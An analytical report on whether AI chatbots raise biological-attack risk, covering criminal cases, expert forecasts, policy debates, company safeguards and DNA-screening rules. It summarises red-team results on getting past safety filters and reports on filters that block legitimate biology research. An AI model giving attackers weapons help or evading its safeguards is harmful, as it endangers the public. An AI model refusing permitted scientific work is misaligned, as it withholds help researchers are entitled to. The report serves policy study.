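On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying Bartkus with chemicals for explosives. News reports on the criminal complaint don't make clear who consulted a chatbot. Fox News' *Large explosion occurs outside Palm Springs fertility clinic* attributed an AI search to Park, while the Los Angeles Times (2025) described research that Bartkus did three days before Park came to stay with him. The two reports may describe the same search.

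Park's alleged help seems to have mattered far more than the chatbot's. The two men met in online forums for people opposed to having children, according to *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025). Prosecutors said Park shipped or paid for about 270 pounds of one chemical and spent two weeks with Bartkus, experimenting in his garage. A chatbot could not have provided the chemicals or the practice. The explosion gutted the clinic and damaged nearby buildings, but the embryos stored there survived.

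The case closest to the one Amodei feared comes from India. In 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and accused him of planning an attack for the Islamic State group with ricin, a poison found in castor beans. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-assisted Google searches. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already online. Google said it did not know enough to comment.

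The doctor's case is better evidence that would-be attackers now use chatbots than that chatbots make them more dangerous. Nobody has published his conversations, so it is impossible to say whether the advice was correct or whether he needed it, given his medical training. Police arrested him before any attack took place. Ricin is also a poison, so it cannot spread from person to person and start an epidemic.

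In all three cases, people seem to have used a chatbot much like a search engine. To show that AI made a difference, investigators would need more specific evidence, such as a mistake the chatbot corrected or a step the person had failed to work out without it. None of the public accounts describes anything like that.

### No known AI-enabled biological attack

Transformer reported in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened, and none of the cases made public later in the year was one. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

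An attack could go unrecognized. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. Even if investigators knew an attack had occurred, they would learn about a chatbot's role only if they recovered the conversations or the attacker told them.

The absence of a known attack is also weak evidence because biological attacks are rare. The New York Times counts a few dozen since 1970, most of them small, or about two every three years. If AI had doubled that rate after Amodei's testimony, the expected number by July 2026 would have been about four instead of two, a difference small enough that random variation could easily hide it.

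## Expert forecasts and the dispute over priorities

In a 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities. AI already had at least one of those abilities, years before most of the experts expected it. Amodei's 2023 forecast has also proved right about AI's scientific knowledge, but nobody has shown that AI gives novices the practical help he feared. Critics say such warnings draw attention away from people AI harms today. Experiments with 10,800 people found little sign of this in public opinion, though public opinion does not determine government priorities.

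### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, and the others knew one of the two. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios about what LLMs might be able to do by early 2026, and for some scenarios in which companies and governments had taken precautions.

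| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with precautions | 0.4% |

The precautions were to keep the files of leading models private, stop users from tricking models into giving dangerous answers, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a risk of 0.3 percent would add up to about a 3 percent chance of an epidemic over ten years, and a risk of 1.5 percent to about 14 percent.

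The experts gave a higher estimate for the second scenario, in which AI does very well on a written test, than for the third, in which half of all non-experts could make a flu virus. This is odd, because the third sounds more dangerous. The figures are rough and the difference may be noise, but the experts may also have assumed that a model that good at virology could help with worse things than influenza.

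The virology scenario had already come true. When the institute and SecureBio gave the test to teams of virologists, they found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, matched the best team. Most survey participants had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thinks AI had probably also gained a second ability covered by the survey, answering long questions about creating biological threats.

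The 1.5 percent figure is the experts' estimate for a hypothetical future, not for the present. They may have assumed that a model that scored so high on the test would also be good at helping people in a laboratory. If it is not, the test matters less than they thought.

### A second survey, after the laboratory trial

A later survey did not show the fivefold increase. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial and to estimate the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. AI had already matched the best virologists by the time of the survey, but the median estimate was still 0.3 percent. The surveys are not strictly comparable, because they involved different groups and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some forecasters may also have expected safeguards to cancel out the added risk.

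The forecasters disagreed widely, which the median alone does not show. A quarter of them put the annual risk at 0.005 percent or less, at most one outbreak in 20,000 years, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least one a century.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning that LLMs had not helped novices overall. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. Their answers were also closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts, so conformity may partly explain this.

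Experts in the 2025 survey underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test, and experts in the second survey overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40 percent of novices with LLMs would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16 percent, and the actual rate was 5.2 percent. With only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the people who know most about viruses are the best judges of this risk.

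The forecasters also said that their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent if a new trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with LLMs and only 5 percent without. They thought that five times as much success in the laboratory would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles. If someone repeated the trial, they expected just 7 percent of novices with LLMs to succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. They made these forecasts before other researchers reported, in November 2026, that wrong advice from the models had caused many of the failures.

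### How much the numbers can support

Parry and colleagues counted accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as well as deliberate attacks. Their 0.3 percent estimate therefore covers more than terrorism, and LLMs might affect the risks of accidents and attacks quite differently. Righetti's model for GovAI, which covered only deliberate epidemics, gave estimates of a similar size. This agreement provides weak support for the estimates, because they all rest on the judgment of people who read much the same research.

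Nobody will be able to check the estimates soon. Even if the true risk is 1.5 percent, 2028 has a 98.5 percent chance of passing without such an epidemic. At that rate, people would cause one only about every 67 years on average.

It is also hard to separate the effects of AI from other changes that accompany it. A world in which AI advances quickly may differ in other ways, such as having better vaccines or more political conflict. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about several kinds of AI harm under different rates of progress. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) says that comparing the answers can only "partially identify" the risk that rapid progress adds.

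The surveys are most useful for showing what informed people believe and which evidence would change their minds, and much less useful for measuring the risk itself.

### Scoring "two to three years"

Amodei's forecast can be checked more directly because it was mainly about what models could do. He predicted this would happen two to three years after his testimony, between July 2025 and July 2026.

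| Question | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Do models have expert scientific knowledge? | They outscored virologists on written troubleshooting by April 2025 | Right, and slightly early |
| Can they fill in every step of a biological attack? | The best virus protocol that biologists wrote with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 still had two critical failures | Not shown |
| Do they help novices? | Novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but did no better overall in the laboratory with mid-2025 models | Right on paper, unproven in practice |
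| Has anyone used AI to carry out a biological attack? | No known case | Not part of the forecast |

The second row matters most because Amodei had warned that models might supply all the missing steps. The evidence for that row is incomplete because companies do not publish everything they test. Amodei later said that biological risks "may soon follow", which suggests that his forecast had not come true by the time he expected.

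Since Amodei never predicted an attack, the last row counts neither for the forecast nor against it.

Broader expert reviews are similarly mixed. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, says several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This is a much weaker finding than showing that the models would provide such help. The report also says it is hard to judge how much material obstacles still hold attackers back.

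NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, drew on interviews with 21 experts in late 2025 and says LLMs perform at expert level in biology. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia academic's post about the international report, describes "a fundamental shift" over the past year in what AI means for biological research. These judgments rely heavily on the same tests, so they add little to the evidence about laboratory work.

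### The case for putting present harms first

Some researchers objected to warnings about future AI before Amodei testified. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking companies to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of LLMs, replied three days later.

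In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-made media. But they said the letter ignored existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" hides who is responsible, because people who see AI as an independent being may blame the software instead of the company that built it or the official who used it. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

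Bender and Alex Hanna made a similar argument in Scientific American, where their list of real harms began with wrongful arrests. In June 2023, the journal *Nature* took a similar position in an editorial whose title included the words "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". It also argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investors and weakening the case for regulation.

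The argument about distraction depends on attention and money being limited. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) cites the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who made this point about research funding. A senator who spends an hour on engineered viruses can't spend that hour on hiring software. The people who lose out are often those with the least influence, such as a family that has to repay years of childcare benefits, while the gains from preventing a future disaster are uncertain.

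The record of biased systems supports much of this argument. These systems have harmed people, and in the Dutch scandal and the DOGE grant cancellations, officials were largely at fault, rather than software acting on its own. The point about companies' motives is weaker, because a company can profit from a warning that is also true.

The critics were mainly attacking the idea that AI itself might wipe out humanity. An AI-assisted biological attack would require only a malicious person and a sufficiently accurate source of advice, not a digital mind. Researchers can at least test how accurate the advice is, so this danger is harder to dismiss as imaginary in 2026 than it was in 2023. But the objection about limited attention applies to biology just as much as to runaway AI.

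Some later critics are less dismissive. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that their organization, AlgorithmWatch, takes short-, medium- and long-term risks seriously. They object to both optimistic and pessimistic extremes, and think ideas such as superintelligence hinder effective rules.

### The case for acting early on a rare disaster

The philosopher Huw Price thinks *Nature* overlooked a basic rule of safety. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he writes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test.

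Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that a seal might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while its own engineers thought the risk was closer to one in 100. The engineers could not prove that the launch would fail, and Price argues that they should not have had to, given what was at stake.

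In the 2025 survey's influenza scenario, precautions lowered the experts' median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 people, that reduction would save an average of 850 lives a year (0.0085 × 100,000). Even if the experts overstated the effect tenfold, it would still save an average of 85 lives a year, and a severe epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people.

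One objection is that this reasoning could justify almost anything, because even a minuscule probability seems to demand action if the possible catastrophe is large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price replies that people have to rely on experts to sort serious warnings from silly ones, and that the probabilities experts give for AI disasters are far from minuscule. This reply is reasonable, but the surveys show that experts differ widely and can badly misjudge what AI does in a laboratory.

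Price's rule also addresses only whether a danger deserves attention, not how much of a budget it should get. It gives no reason to neglect present harms, and Price does not want people to neglect them. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, Price and Connelly called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. The line between the two groups of risks was never very clear. For example, the same paper listed the use of LLMs to develop weapons of mass destruction among the *near-term* threats.

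### Shared causes and remedies

A third view is that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future harms can often support the same policies. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. They suggest that both groups could support rules against AI-made disinformation, limits on military AI, and more care in publishing research that others could misuse.

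Stix and Maas argue that experts who quarrel in public lose influence. Researchers in nanotechnology split into hostile camps in the early 2000s and, in their view, missed a chance to shape policy. Scientists who opposed missile defenses during the Cold War agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited those defenses. These are only a few cases, and they differed in other ways, so they illustrate the argument but do not prove it.

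Stix and Maas also admit that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, or be too vague to achieve anything. For example, people can endorse "responsible AI" without agreeing on any test that companies must pass.

Sætra and Danaher would use ordinary risk management, placing each risk on a chart by its likelihood and impact. On their chart, bias is extremely likely but has a lower impact than extinction, which is unlikely but would have the greatest possible impact. An organization can then respond to each in proportion. Sætra and Danaher compare this to a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year while preparing for changes that could eventually put it out of business. They doubt that every critic would accept the method, because some consider the choice of which risks to chart political in itself. Bender, for example, has said that people who focus on extinction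 are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

Others think the risks are connected. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh call it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as unrelated. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extreme ones.

Work on AI bias and work on biological risk overlap mostly in the institutions they need. Both would benefit from independent testing, mandatory incident reports, and legal responsibility for harm. The technical work overlaps much less, and some remedies may conflict. Gebru and colleagues want companies to reveal how they build and train their models, but people worried about biological weapons may want some of those details kept secret.

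### Testing whether warnings distract people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). One group read five news items about AI's threats to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

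The warnings about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third, though the smaller rise may be due to chance. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

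In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The third experiment did not reproduce it, and is probably more reliable because it was larger and each person rated every kind of outcome instead of only one.

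This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about politics, because participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, while critics worry about the effect of years of news coverage. Survey participants can also say they are very worried about everything without having to choose between priorities, as a government with a fixed budget must.

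Campaigners may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not led to lasting public pressure. They found that concern about AI rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

### The British institute that dropped bias

When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. On February 14, 2025, a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it "will not focus on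 bias or freedom of speech".

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, unless the institute had never done much work on bias. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, for example through a competition to develop ways of reducing it. He did not say in the letter how much money either effort would get.

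Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was "deeply concerned" that a British government agency had dropped its focus on bias in AI (The Independent, *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). AI Now (2025), an American research institute, was more worried about the agency's partnership with a defense laboratory, because it thinks using the most advanced AI for national security itself creates security risks.

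The institute gave up work on bias while concentrating on weapons, as critics had feared a public body would. This does not show that warnings about the future caused the change, since the government had also changed and wanted AI to promote economic growth. The institute's work still covers present harms, including fraud and child abuse, and it continued to study misinformation, including in its trials of chatbots and voters.

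Other British bodies have kept testing for bias. Ten months after the announcement, the government published the National Physical Laboratory's test of police face-matching software. But dividing the work among several bodies can succeed only if they share their findings, as the data-protection regulator's complaint about that test showed.

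## Whether safeguards hold back dangerous scientific help

Amodei's forecast of dangerous scientific help applied only if companies and governments failed to adopt adequate safeguards. AI companies have since added many, and tests suggest these make misuse slower and harder but do not prevent it. The public record does not show how many harmful requests still get through. The strictest filters have also kept biologists from using the best models for legitimate research, and these filters cannot control models that anyone can download. In the United States, most safeguards against AI-assisted biology are still voluntary.

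### How companies decide that a model needs more protection

Leading AI companies set thresholds in advance for dangerous abilities, such as giving people with basic scientific training real help toward a biological weapon. Anthropic's policy requires the company to add stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

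Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was in the uncertain group. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the stronger safeguards, though it had decided that its previous model did not. It activated them anyway because it expected a future model to cross the threshold and wanted to practice using them. It also said it might remove them if it found that Opus 4 did not need them.

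Four months later, Anthropic explained in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Being unable to rule out this risk does not establish that the model would provide that help.

The evidence at the time was mixed. People with Opus 4 had written much better plans than people with only the internet, but in a 2024 laboratory trial, Anthropic saw no sign that an earlier version of Claude helped. That trial could hardly have detected a benefit, because it had only eight participants and fairly basic tasks, and those without Claude did surprisingly well.

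OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* had argued that it would be unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing safeguards.

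Anthropic made a stronger claim about Claude Fable 5, the public model it built on Mythos 5 and released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), its assessments show that the model "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious user. This goes beyond saying that such uplift can't be ruled out, but it is still a judgment based on tests, not on a published laboratory trial.

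### Refusals, filters and account checks

Developers first train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but some public models have still discussed biological weapons with scientists.

Companies therefore add filters, also called classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that read the user's request and the model's answer and block harmful material. Anthropic writes rules about what to allow, generates examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and trains the filter to tell them apart. The filter on Opus 4 targeted extended help with weapons rather than single facts that anyone could look up. "We're trying to really narrowly target the most pernicious," Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

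In January 2025, Anthropic tested an early version of these filters against 10,000 computer-written attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Without the filters, 86 percent of the attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4 percent with them. However, the company ran the test itself, and a low success rate per attempt offers less protection against someone who can keep trying. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. According to TIME, that program had found one serious bypass by the time Opus 4 came out, and the company had fixed it.

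Outside experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the time they needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Most people are less skilled than these testers, so the safeguards may hold back novices better than experts.

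Companies also check conversations afterward with slower, more powerful software and ban accounts that break the rules. A ban may only delay a determined group, as it did in Anthropic's chikungunya case.

Someone who stole the model's files could run the model without these controls. Anthropic says it uses more than 100 security measures to prevent such theft. One of them limits how fast data can leave its systems, so copying a large model's files would take a long time and give staff a chance to notice.

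### The cost to biologists

Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because few people want to cause harm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten of every million biology questions are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It would stop nine or ten dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. This is why developers cannot easily catch the last few dangerous requests without annoying many more legitimate users.

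Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, deliberately accepting a very high rate of false alarms. It sent those questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, and users who asked about laboratory results or symptoms could trigger the switch. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the launch quickly drew a backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic told users when it switched models for a biology question, but Fortune (2026) reported that users were not told when a different restriction, on some AI research, weakened the answers.

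Anthropic replied that it had known the filter would frustrate people, but that developing a more precise one first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August it introduced a more precise filter, which cut the number of biology-related switches by about 85 percent. Anthropic said the new filter would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests but did not say how many it missed, so the 85 percent figure does not show whether the new filter is as safe as the old one.

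The change mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use it for much of their work. Some of that work unavoidably looks dangerous. Scientists have to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying snake venom.

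Anthropic's own research shows the kind of help that safeguards kept from scientists. In August the company announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says the company used both Mythos and Opus models, and acknowledges that the most capable model blocked such tasks for customers.

It is unclear how much the switch to Opus 5 protects the public. Opus 5 did almost as well as Mythos 5 on the Virology Capabilities Test. If those scores are a good guide, the switch takes little knowledge away from malicious users or from scientists. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology, and the difference may be larger on long projects than on short questions. But Opus 5 still drafted the smallpox-related grant application.

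Vetted access is meant to resolve the conflict by giving approved scientists a model with looser filters. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus models in late August, but the first participants had joined a program that Anthropic was setting up with the US government. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now offers approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work.

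There seems to be no published evidence on how well this vetting works. Checking qualifications would not be enough, since all five of Anthropic's worrying cases involved working scientists. Strict checks on institutions could exclude honest researchers at small companies or in poorer countries.

### Models that anyone can download

Filters and account checks work because users reach the model through the company's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter and retrain it not to refuse. The developer cannot ban that person or take the model back. Company safeguards therefore protect the public only while downloadable models remain much less capable than restricted ones.

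The *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at four to eight months in late 2025. OpenAI's o3 rivaled the best team of virologists in April 2025, so if biology followed the same pattern, open-weight models would have matched it by about the end of that year. But the estimate is now a year old, and the gap can vary by subject.

OpenAI made a more direct comparison in August 2025, before it released an open-weight model called gpt-oss. To imitate what a malicious user might do, its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology. The copy still did worse than o3, which was four months old, and was at most slightly better than existing open-weight models. This suggests that open-weight models were more than four months behind closed ones at the time. OpenAI had an interest in finding the model safe to release, but its method is good because it tests what people could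 turn the model into rather than the version the company publishes.

Specialized biological tools raise the same problem. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, RAND's Steph Guerra said that open tools and data worry her more than those of drug companies, which already restrict access. She thinks AI has not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds. She suggests keeping most biological data open while limiting the most easily misused datasets to legitimate scientists. Evo's developers similarly left human viruses out of its training data. Such limits can slow research, and they must be in place before release.

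The experts who thought precautions could cut the risk of an epidemic by about two-thirds assumed that the files of leading models would stay private and that companies would screen DNA orders. Screening can work regardless of which model a person has used.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Before filling an order, a company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. This screening began voluntarily. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and private groups developed the first screening software a few years later, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

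Voluntary screening has left gaps. ARI (2026), a campaign group, reports that in tests some American suppliers shipped orders without checking them. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes screening as uneven across the industry and predicts that software relying on lists of known threats will become less effective as AI designs new ones. AI could therefore weaken one of the main safeguards against its misuse unless the software improves.

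On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen orders, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. The machines will have to block jobs that an approved screening system has not authorized. Suppliers mostly certified their own compliance under the 2024 rules, but the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening systems, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

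Researchers who violate the policy can lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution. But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A supplier with only private customers therefore has little reason to pay for screening.

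Specialists welcomed the new US policy on screening synthetic DNA, with reservations. Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Kevin Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of the wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States and that screening is one of many defenses. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

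Even campaigners for screening do not expect it to be complete soon. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting the first target could still leave up to a fifth of suppliers not running both checks.

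### What the law requires in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
| EU code of practice for those models | Voluntary | Developers who sign it agree to detailed ways of meeting these duties, including for biological weapons |
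| California's frontier AI law | Binding since January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties to California's |
| US policy on DNA orders | Binding on recipients of federal life-science funding once phased in | They must buy from approved suppliers |
| US bills on DNA orders | Not law | Suppliers would have to screen whether or not the buyer has federal funding |
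| Companies' own thresholds, filters and vetted access | Mostly voluntary | Each company decides |

The EU's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties also cover open-weight models if they are powerful enough, though fining a developer does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. The Act lets a developer choose its own methods if it can show that they reduce the risk enough, and it does not require a particular biology filter.

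California's law makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow its published plan. A company with a weak plan could still comply with the law, as long as it described the plan honestly. This is consistent with Gounder's observation that no US law required Anthropic to build the filter that caught some of the worrying biology requests.

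In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA, along with leaders of companies that make it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). This was easy for the AI companies to support, since other businesses would do the screening. The DNA companies' support is more significant, although firms that already screen would benefit if their competitors also had to pay for it.

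Congress has bipartisan bills on gene synthesis screening. The Senate bill, S. 3741, from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and realistic tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could also change practice abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers. Any bill not enacted by early January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.
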